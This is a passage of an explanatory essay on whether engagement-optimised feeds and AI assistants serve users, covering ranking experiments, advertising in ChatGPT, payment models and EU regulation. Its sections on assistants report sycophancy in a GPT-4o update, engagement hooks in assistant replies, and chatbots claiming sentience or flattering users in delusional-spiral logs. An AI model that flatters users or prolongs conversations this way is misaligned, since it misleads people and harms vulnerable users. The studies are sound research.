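Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero correlation between X's ranking and the ranking by users' values is weak evidence for this, because a random order would also have almost no correlation with X's. The experiments tested whether users could recognise a feed ranked by their values, but not whether they enjoyed it more or would still choose it after a week.

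### Switching the algorithm off and on

Chronological feeds allow a longer test, because platforms have kept some users on them for months or years. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological timeline. This group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021).

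*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles results of this kind from a workshop with staff of seven large platforms and from published and leaked documents. Twitter users in the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook and Instagram put some users on largely chronological feeds in 2020, the time they spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People with engagement-based feeds are also more likely to keep coming back, which platforms call retention.

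Retention is the strongest evidence in these tests that engagement-based ranking serves users, because opening an app is a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. But habit can also bring people back, as Allcott and colleagues' experiment with payments suggests, so some of the extra visits to an engagement-based feed may come from stronger habit rather than a better feed.

Platforms' normal ranking doesn't only reward engagement. It also pushes down spam, clickbait and abuse, and a chronological feed may lose some of these controls. In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when users switched to chronological feeds. Comparing the two feeds therefore can't show what would happen if a platform kept its quality controls and gave engagement less weight.

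These tests provide little evidence of how users felt. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues measured well-being as well as engagement. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

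Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Neither change had a significant effect on well-being. The published figures make it unlikely that switching the algorithm off improved well-being by more than about 0.03 standard deviations. This is less than the 0.060 that people gained by leaving Facebook, although the two studies used different indexes. The well-being estimate for switching the algorithm on comes from a smaller group and is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall of about 0.10.

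Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from entertainment accounts were about a fifth more common. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts. Users who switched it on moved towards conservative positions on current issues by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched it off did not move back.

Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this difference to the accounts people follow. With the algorithm on, users started following more accounts run by conservative activists. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still contained posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been different to begin with.

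In all the comparisons with chronological feeds, including the Twitter audit, the algorithm may already have shaped whom people follow. If so, switching it off removes only part of its influence, and a finding of no effect doesn't mean that the algorithm never had one.

### Months with more constructive posts

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, since nobody designed it to benefit users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings intended to reduce political hostility or inform people better. A browser extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking.

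Two of the new rankings moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and careful reasoning. One of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, either with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans or with ones that both sides were likely to find valuable. The last added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

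On average, the new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, where it was 0.068 and 0.064 standard deviations respectively. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome ideas are unpleasant to read, and that the new posts may have displaced posts from accounts users had chosen to follow.

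Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which may be good for the country without making users better off. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and insults down reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant decline in users' experiences. It was the best of the five rankings for society and users together.

Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. In the formal models, the provider has already found the ranking that gets the most engagement. X apparently had not, at least for people using it on a computer. It may have been maximising something else, such as use on phones, or it may not have found the best ranking. When a provider falls short of its goal, a different feed can be better for both the provider and its users.

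A similar experiment on Bluesky had a more favourable result. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for the eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third demoted toxic posts and extremely frequent posters while promoting constructive dialogue.

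Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased political content and moral outrage by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The engagement-based feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Brady's third feed most resembled the ranking by Stray and colleagues that promoted constructive posts and demoted insults. Neither significantly worsened users' experiences. The rankings that did brought in material users had not asked for. This suggests that people don't much miss toxic posts, but may mind when a platform adds posts it thinks are good for them. The comparison is rough, because Bluesky's users lean left and may have joined it to get away from other platforms.

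Both experiments lasted longer than most but left much of the system unchanged. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Participants were also a tiny share of each platform's users, so creators had no reason to post anything different. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking, because politicians and journalists would then gain from posting more constructively.

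### What platforms' own tests found

Facebook changed its news feed ranking for everyone in 2018. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The new formula still ranked posts by engagement, but it gave more weight to comments and shares and less to passive viewing.

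The change had a reasonable rationale. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that active engagement, such as a long comment, is usually a better predictor than a quick click of whether a user will come back. But people also comment on things that make them angry. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked documents in which Facebook researchers warned that the new formula rewarded outrage. That year, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

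This fits the Twitter audit, where engagement was a worse guide to what users wanted when the posts were political. Several workshop participants had also found that the conflict between engagement and quality was strongest for political and health content, and two other platforms said they ranked such content differently. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. A single set of weights may therefore work well for holiday photos but badly for election news.

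Tests that ran for longer sometimes reversed the first result, as in these three cases from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time, not clicks alone | Clicks fall | Retention rises |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time is 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time recovers and is higher after three months |
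| Facebook removes quality terms, such as the one against clickbait, for some users | Users see 0.4% more posts after one month | Activity is lower after two years |

Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that judged these cases by early engagement alone would have rejected both of YouTube's changes and adopted Facebook's. Teams have a reason to judge this way because they often have targets for short-run engagement, as Cunningham points out in *Ranking by Engagement*. Some of the conflict between engagement and welfare may therefore come from measuring engagement over too short a period. A patient provider would remove clickbait for its own benefit, just as Besbes and colleagues' patient provider has more reason to explore niche tastes.

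Higher long-run engagement doesn't by itself show that users are better off. People may be less likely to leave a feed with less clickbait because they like it more, but a stronger habit or more friends on the platform would also raise retention. Surveys could help separate these explanations, but they often can't detect the effects of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom move general satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A trial that finds no effect on well-being may therefore have missed a small one.

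Surveys about single posts are more sensitive, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them in ranking. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers. A feed ranked by predicted answers is therefore quite different from one ranked by actual answers, and users may not know what is good for them.

Outsiders also see only some of the results. The workshop's conclusion that quality often raises retention is based partly on what participants remembered and were free to share. That conclusion and the companies' published successes with survey-based ranking probably make engagement and welfare look easier to reconcile than they are.

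Facebook's test of removing quality terms is less open to this doubt. Its long-run result became public through a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz rather than a company announcement, and it doesn't make a team that measures success monthly look good. But the test measured only what users did, and two years of lower activity could mean that they were fed up with clickbait or had found something better to do.

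## AI assistants and the length of the conversation

Unlike a feed, which selects from posts other people have written, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes the information itself, so its provider can influence how much the user learns from each reply. When the phone buyer asks which phone to choose, the assistant can recommend one straight away, or it can give a few facts and offer to say more. It could even use dilution and keep the decisive comparison for the tenth reply. Users also describe their needs and doubts as they go, which gives the provider a good idea of what they want. Hébert and Zhong assume a provider that controls the whole flow of information and knows its users' preferences perfectly, and an assistant comes closer to this than a feed does.

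But users also have more control over an assistant. They can ask for a one-line answer or ask a rival assistant the same question. Most assistants draw on similar public facts about phones, so their information is a close substitute in Knoepfle's sense, and none of them can take up much of the buyer's time in exchange for it. People who want finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a contract, will notice if it takes ten exchanges instead of one. Each reply also uses computing time that the provider has to pay for. If a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, a longer conversation lowers the provider's profit unless it makes the subscriber more likely to renew.

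Engagement and user welfare could still diverge in two ways. The provider may want people to use the assistant for longer, most obviously because it sells advertising. Or it may train the assistant on users' approval, which rewards pleasing answers even if nobody at the company cares how long conversations last.

### Advertising in the conversation

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, to free users and to subscribers on its cheapest plan ($8 a month in the US). In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

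OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. eMarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* puts its annualised revenue at $100 million in March and $1 billion by the end of August. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

Advertisers can pay for each view or each valid click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, so more conversations give the company more chances to earn money, whatever its policy on time spent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system chooses the advertisements and another writes the replies. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but OpenAI could still train the assistant in ways that bring people back more often. Users can't check what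 OpenAI trains the assistant to do, so they have to rely on the company's promise.

OpenAI also limits use in ways that a company trying to maximise time spent on its product would not. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Without advertising, a free user's extra messages only cost the company money. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes checks meant to keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. If the checks work, OpenAI earns no advertising revenue directly from those conversations, though people who return for comfort may also have other conversations that carry advertisements.

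In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was testing advertisements in the processing time between prompts, as Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*. The first were to appear while ChatGPT generates an image. These look like the advertising breaks in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, except that generating an image takes time even without an advertisement. A longer wait also doesn't necessarily earn more if advertisers pay by the view or click.

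### When an advertisement is worth showing

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that Google has put advertisements in its AI products, while Anthropic has kept its assistant free of them. They model a provider that offers free answers and a paid subscription, and ask when it should add an advertisement to a free answer.

In their model, the user either reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Reading answers without advertisements builds up good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Reading answers with advertisements makes them more likely to leave, although it can also make an advertisement-free subscription more attractive. Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, so the provider should show the advertisement if

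chance that the user reads the answer × advertising revenue ≥ future value lost by showing it

Suppose an advertisement earns 5 cents when the user reads the answer, and the user reads 80% of answers that carry advertisements. Showing it earns 4 cents on average. If it also lowers the provider's expected future earnings from this user from $10.00 to $9.95, the provider loses 5 cents to gain 4 and should leave it out. If the user minds advertisements less, and expected future earnings fall by only 2 cents, the provider should show it.

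The provider therefore shows fewer advertisements to people who dislike them and more on topics where advertisements earn more. It has a particular reason to hold back advertisements when someone is about to subscribe, because one more good answer may persuade them. This reason is stronger when the subscription price is higher and weaker when subscribers cost more to serve.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also conclude that competition reduces advertising, but this depends heavily on their assumption that stronger rivals increase the long-term advantage of advertisement-free answers. Stronger rivals could also reduce that advantage, since a provider has less to lose by annoying users who will probably leave anyway.

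In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, a provider that always showed advertisements earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers. Switching to advertisement-free answers later did not make up for the loss. The best policy showed some advertisements and adjusted them to each user's history.

A patient provider in this model limits its advertising for its own benefit, much as a patient feed removes clickbait. But it can only choose whether to add an advertisement. It can't make its answers longer, vaguer or more flattering. If flattery also brought users back, the provider's patience would give it a reason to flatter them.

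### Training on approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

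OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.7, while on users' thumbs-up/down ratings they score 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.74. If they count for 60%, the scores are 0.76 and 0.82, so training favours flattery. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it uses for these signals.

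The tests before launch did not catch the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

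Users' approval is enough to explain this episode, even if OpenAI did not aim to make conversations longer. The two causes can still overlap, because OpenAI also looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version. A flattering model that people used more would have looked better on both approval and usage.

A thumbs-up states approval more directly than a click does, much like the survey answers that video platforms now use to correct for engagement. The GPT-4o update shows that this kind of feedback can also mislead, since users may be delighted with bad advice when they have just received it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), argues more generally that regret, or progress towards a goal, may appear only weeks after a conversation, and that providers rarely measure either. Ratings of single replies are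 plentiful, so providers train on those instead. The paper adds that retention targets and charging by use also encourage providers to favour short-term signals over these later outcomes.

### Replies that invite another message

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that may make users too attached to an assistant or keep them talking. One such behaviour is the engagement hook, anything in a reply that prolongs the conversation, draws the user back later or encourages emotional dependence when the user didn't ask for it. Examples include cliffhangers and reminders that the assistant is always there.

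The researchers used 969 opening messages, of which 322 came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The other 647 were real messages that language models had rewritten. Each model answered every message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers. It found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. The researchers checked for hooks only where an earlier model had already produced one, so this figure doesn't show how common hooks are in ordinary replies.

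The figure also depends on which model judges the replies. GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same replies. Claude's lower figure is more credible, since human annotators agreed with its verdicts on hooks 82.5% of the time and with GPT-5.4's only 57.5% of the time. Small changes in the wording of a user's message reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. It can be hard to tell a hook from a useful suggestion, for example when the phone buyer asks about cameras and the assistant offers to compare batteries as well.

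Hooks were also common later in conversations. Huang and colleagues collected 229 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one was not. More than half of them, 126, contained a hook.

Providers can evidently reduce such behaviour. Across all nine behaviours in the test, the lowest rate for any model fell from 27.2% in April 2026 to 13.8% in September, when xAI released Grok 4.7. xAI's earlier model, Grok 3, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. Grok 4.7 also did best on hooks. The opening messages had been public since May, so developers could have trained on them, but Grok 4.7 also had the lowest overall rate on the longer conversations, which the researchers kept private.

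Huang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what happened to users. They did not test whether hooks make conversations longer, or whether assistants hold back useful information to keep people talking. The second test would be the closest to Hébert and Zhong's model, and would need to compare how soon different assistants give a user the information needed for a decision.

### What comes before a long conversation

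*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as suicidal thoughts or a suggestion that the chatbot was sentient. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

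The researchers then counted how many messages followed each one before the conversation ended, adjusting for its position in the conversation. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, were followed by more than twice as many messages as those that didn't. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient or told the user that their ideas had grand significance.

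These are correlations. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people who have already fallen for a chatbot may both write more romantic messages and stay longer. The chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages after the user had done so, which suggests it often followed the user's lead. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, so the results may not hold for ordinary users.

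Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Their definition is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which 36.3% of the messages did. But 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, which is harder to defend as ordinary politeness.

Some of these users had also become attached to a particular chatbot. They developed rituals to carry its memory and personality from one conversation to the next, and feared that the company would erase it. A rival assistant can supply the same facts about phones, but it can't replace a companion that seems to share a history with the user. Competition therefore protects these users less than the phone buyer.

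Companion apps are built for this kind of use. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured welfare with a questionnaire on psychological and social well-being. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them a year later, and used them more for companionship. A provider that judged success by retention would count these heavier users among its best customers.

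Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Each additional standard deviation in the intensity of initial use was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Time spent with other people accounted for roughly a quarter of the association between later use and well-being. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The rest of the association was not statistically significant.

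This is also a correlation, even though the researchers adjusted for people's initial well-being. They measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being together in the second survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Losing touch with friends, for example, may make someone feel worse and lead them to use a chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

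Experiments can separate these explanations. In a randomised trial cited by Moore and colleagues, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot saw their symptoms improve more than those on a waiting list did. The chatbot was designed for treatment, so the trial doesn't show that an assistant trained on approval, or a companion app that depends on repeat use, would also help.

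## Changes to payment, metrics and user control

A provider can change how it charges, what it measures and how much control it gives users, and governments can push it to do so. Whether a change helps depends on why engagement and welfare diverged. For example, a daily time limit helps people who scroll on impulse but not the rational phone buyer.

### Taxes and faster answers

Hébert and Zhong don't discuss taxes, but their model implies that a proportional tax on what providers earn from attention would do nothing for users. The provider chooses the plan with the highest expected engagement, E[G(q) − G(prior)]. A tax at rate *t* multiplies its earnings from every plan by (1 − *t*), so its best plan stays the same. With a 30% tax, the phone buyer still waits 0.42 units of time on average for a signal that is right 92.4% of the time, and still gains nothing. By the model's standard of welfare,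 a tax heavy enough to close the provider down therefore wouldn't hurt the buyer either.

A limit on viewing time has less certain effects. Suppose a tax takes everything the provider earns beyond an average of 0.11 units per user. The provider could respond by offering the signal buyers would choose for themselves, which would leave buyers 0.24 better off. But it would earn just as much by turning away 74% of buyers immediately and making the rest wait for the 92.4% signal, in which case no buyer would gain.

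A tax can change what users see if it applies to only some content. For example, the provider that earns half as much from attention to phones as to headphones gives phone advice that is right 88% of the time and adds a little headphone content. A 20% tax on its headphone revenue would make it drop the headphone content and raise the accuracy of its phone advice to 92.4%. Buyers would choose better phones, but they would spend 0.42 units of time instead of 0.38, and their surplus would still be zero.

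In this model, tools that help people learn faster also leave them no better off. If better summaries raised the buyer's attention capacity, χ, from 1 to 1.25, a buyer who controlled the flow of information would gain 0.29 instead of 0.24. When the provider controls it, the provider raises the accuracy of its signal to 98.2%, and the longer wait cancels the buyer's whole benefit. Cutting the cost of time, κ, from 2 to 1.6 leads to the same signal and also leaves the buyer with zero surplus.

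This stops when κ/χ falls below about 1.44, because the full truth is then worth more than the time it takes to absorb. A provider that earns only from learning has nothing more to teach at that point, so the buyer can keep some surplus, but a provider that earns from time spent could still delay the answer.

A better alternative helps buyers, as advice from a friend would. If a public review service offered advice worth 0.24 after allowing for the time it took, the provider could keep buyers only by sending the signal they would choose for themselves. Buyers would benefit even if they never used the public service.

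### Charging for entry

Suppose instead that the provider earns nothing from attention and charges a flat fee for entry. Assume that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to the buyer. The buyer will pay up to the value of the better decision minus the cost of waiting:

Highest fee = (2*p* − 1) − 2(ln 2 − h(*p*))

This is also the buyer's surplus before the fee, so the provider earns the most by sending the 73.1% signal the buyer would choose. It can charge about 0.24 for that signal.

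The fee removes the wasted time, but a provider with no competitors still takes the whole gain. Competitors with the same information would push the fee down towards the cost of providing it, so the buyer would keep most of the 0.24 gain.

Buyers also keep some of the benefit if they differ and the provider can't tell them apart. If half of them have a κ of 2.5, the provider does best by charging everyone about 0.19, which leaves the patient half with 0.05 each.

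Some subscriptions also carry advertisements, as ChatGPT's cheapest plan does. The table shows what the provider would do if it could both charge a fee and earn advertising revenue for each unit of time, with both measured on the same scale.

| Advertising revenue per unit of time | How often the signal is right | Average wait | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
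| 1.0 | 88.1% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 or more | 92.4% | 0.42 | 0 |

Advertising lengthens the wait even for people who pay. Once advertising revenue reaches 1.2 per unit of time, the provider makes entry free and returns to the plan that maximises engagement. A provider limited to either a fee or advertising would choose advertising if it brought in more than about 0.57 per unit of time.

A fee could also help users with an impulsive self. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users gain 5 from a feed with no "moreish" content and 4 when *p* is 0.5, so a provider that earns its money from fees has a reason to keep *p* at zero. This works only if users know what they are buying, because someone who expects *p* to be 0 would pay 5 for a feed worth 4.

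These calculations cover a single question with a single payment. Real subscribers pay every month, and a company may still try to maximise hours of use if it finds that its heaviest users renew most often.

### Breaks and autoplay

Most large platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) ask when a platform would want to suggest breaks itself. In their model, good recommendations make users come back more often, but heavy use wears out their interest, which recovers during breaks. The equations are the ones ecologists use for predators and prey. A platform that uses up people's interest loses their visits, much as foxes starve if they eat too many rabbits.

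Let *b* be the share of the user's requests for content that the platform answers with a suggested break. The model has four constants: α is how fast the habit of using the platform fades, β is how strongly recommendations reinforce it, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast use wears it out. In the long run, the equations give

Rate of requests = (γ/δ) × [1/(1 − *b*) − (α/β)/(1 − *b*)²]

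Breaks can raise this rate only if β is more than twice α. If β is four times α, the platform gets the most requests by answering half of them with a break. The user then makes a third more requests than without breaks but consumes a third less content, because half of the requests lead to none. A platform that counts visits would therefore adopt breaks, but one that sells an advertisement with every post would not.

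Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from two real datasets. In many cases it came close to the best possible schedule of breaks, and it did much better than short-sighted alternatives. They measured engagement, so the results don't show whether the breaks would make people happier.

Turning off autoplay instead gives the reflective self a chance to decide after each video whether to continue. If this lowered *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the average session would fall from 9 items to 6 and the user's gain would rise from 1 to 4. Someone who never watches on impulse would lose only the convenience of autoplay.

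The best evidence from real users is for the daily limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which were hard to override and which people chose with the researchers' help. An off switch in a settings menu has neither advantage.

### Asking users what they want

Surveys and long-term retention targets are remedies for bad measurement. The platforms' own trials suggest that these remedies can improve what people see with little or no loss of engagement. They would make no difference in Hébert and Zhong's model, where the provider already knows exactly what its users value and uses that knowledge to hold their attention.

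Users could also tell the ranking system directly what they want. Platforms already have buttons such as "See less often", but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, cite research showing that people rarely use them and that they often don't work. Their own system takes requests in ordinary language, such as a request for funny posts that aren't mean. It adds one term to the usual ranking formula:

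Score = usual score + *w* × predicted approval, given the request

The weight *w* sets how much the request counts relative to everything else the system knows about the user. In their tests, Carroll and colleagues combined two rankings instead of two scores because this worked better.

Asking a language model to judge every item for every request would be too slow on a platform with billions of posts. Carroll and colleagues therefore had a language model judge films against 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a smaller system to imitate its judgements. The smaller system converts each film into a list of numbers in advance. When a request arrives, it converts the request in the same way and compares the two lists. It can choose candidates this way from the whole catalogue, whereas many earlier tools could only reorder a short list the platform had already picked.

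In one example, the system responded to the request "Movies with a green ogre" with two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

Carroll and colleagues tried the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Compared with ordinary filters, it increased their satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. The result is encouraging, but 19 people who enjoy rating films are probably better than most at saying what they want to watch, and less is at stake in recommending films than in ranking a social feed during an election.

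Feed controls address two explanations for the gap between engagement and user welfare. Someone can ask for long history videos they never get around to clicking on, and someone with a rare taste can describe it instead of waiting for the provider to discover it. The controls do less to restrain a provider that wants to exploit its users. Platforms usually choose ranking weights through experiments, so a provider that judged those experiments by engagement could keep reducing *w*, the weight on requests, until requests no longer lowered engagement. Requests also reveal what people want, which could help the provider take the surplus that users keep in the rational model when it can't tell what they would accept.

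### Users who help each other

People can also try to change what others see. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided interacting with it, to influence other people's feeds. Some users join campaigns to boost creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues show why this can work. Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the choices of similar people, and they can pick up only the stronger patterns in the data. Suppose 90 readers love the same 10 popular books and 10 others love 4 niche books. In the model, the first pattern has a strength of √(90 × 10), or 30, and the second √(10 × 4), or about 6. A system that misses patterns weaker than 10 will recommend the popular books to everyone.

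If enough mainstream readers also interact with one of the niche books, the second pattern becomes strong enough for the system to detect. The system then recommends books that each group likes. But if mainstream readers interact with niche books too much, the system will start to treat them as fans of niche books too.

The researchers tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record their books. They simulated a campaign by 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular young-adult books. Each added one of 10 niche books to their shelf, along with earlier books by some of the same authors. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. A campaign of that size seems unlikely outside a simulation, and its members would need to know which books to boost.

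Such campaigns address the problem that Besbes and colleagues describe, where a provider never learns about rare tastes. They do not weaken the provider and may help it. Fedorova and colleagues point out that people who boost content to protest against an algorithm also give the platform more engagement.

### Auctions for attention

In *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, Lee and Sundaram (2026) propose replacing the ranking formula with an auction for places in followers' feeds. Software would bid on behalf of each person who posts, using a limited budget and basing each bid on how much that person values attention to the post. A winner would pay an amount equal to the value the other bidders lose because the winner got the place. This would leave people little reason to bid more or less than the attention is worth to them.

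An auction alone would favour whoever most wanted to be heard, including people who spread falsehoods. Lee and Sundaram therefore add a tax that cuts the budgets of people whose posts score badly for misinformation, abuse or being uninteresting to readers. Unlike a proportional tax on engagement, this tax changes which posts win.

In simulations, the auctions raised the value people got from attention to their posts by 31.4% on artificial networks and 36.3% on a real one, compared with other ways of building a feed. They also spread attention more evenly. These gains went to the people posting, and the platform would have to decide how much of them to give up to benefit readers.

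Readers in the model also tend to read too much, because they don't give full weight to the effort of continuing. Suppose every post has an interest of 0.5 and the effort of reading the post in position *R* is ((*R* − 1)/10)². A reader who weighs the effort correctly stops after 8 posts, with a total gain of 2.6. One who counts only half of it reads 11 posts and gains 1.65. The auction doesn't correct this, because it only determines which posts appear. The tax also depends on software that can recognise harmful and uninteresting posts. Lee and Sundaram assume this software already exists, so the measurement problem has to be solved before their proposal can be put into practice.

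### The law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that use recommender systems to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce risks to users' well-being. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists further measures for minors, including giving priority to what children say they want over how they behave, and turning off streaks, autoplay and push notifications by default.

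In July 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). The Commission wants Meta to disable both features, and the company could face fines of up to $12 billion.

The Commission has since proposed two laws that would go further, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, and would mainly require companies to provide an off switch.

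Consumer law has traditionally focused on purchases. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating people into scrolling, even if they bought nothing.

The Commission considered making companies turn these features off by default for everyone. It decided against this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects confusing controls that, like cookie banners, annoy people until somebody proposes weakening the law. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who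 supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted these features off by default.

The Commission estimates that the act would prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the expected cost to businesses at €678 million a year. Both figures cover the whole act, which also deals with matters such as influencer marketing and video games, so they are weak evidence of the value of an off switch.

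None of this is law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. The wider package would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

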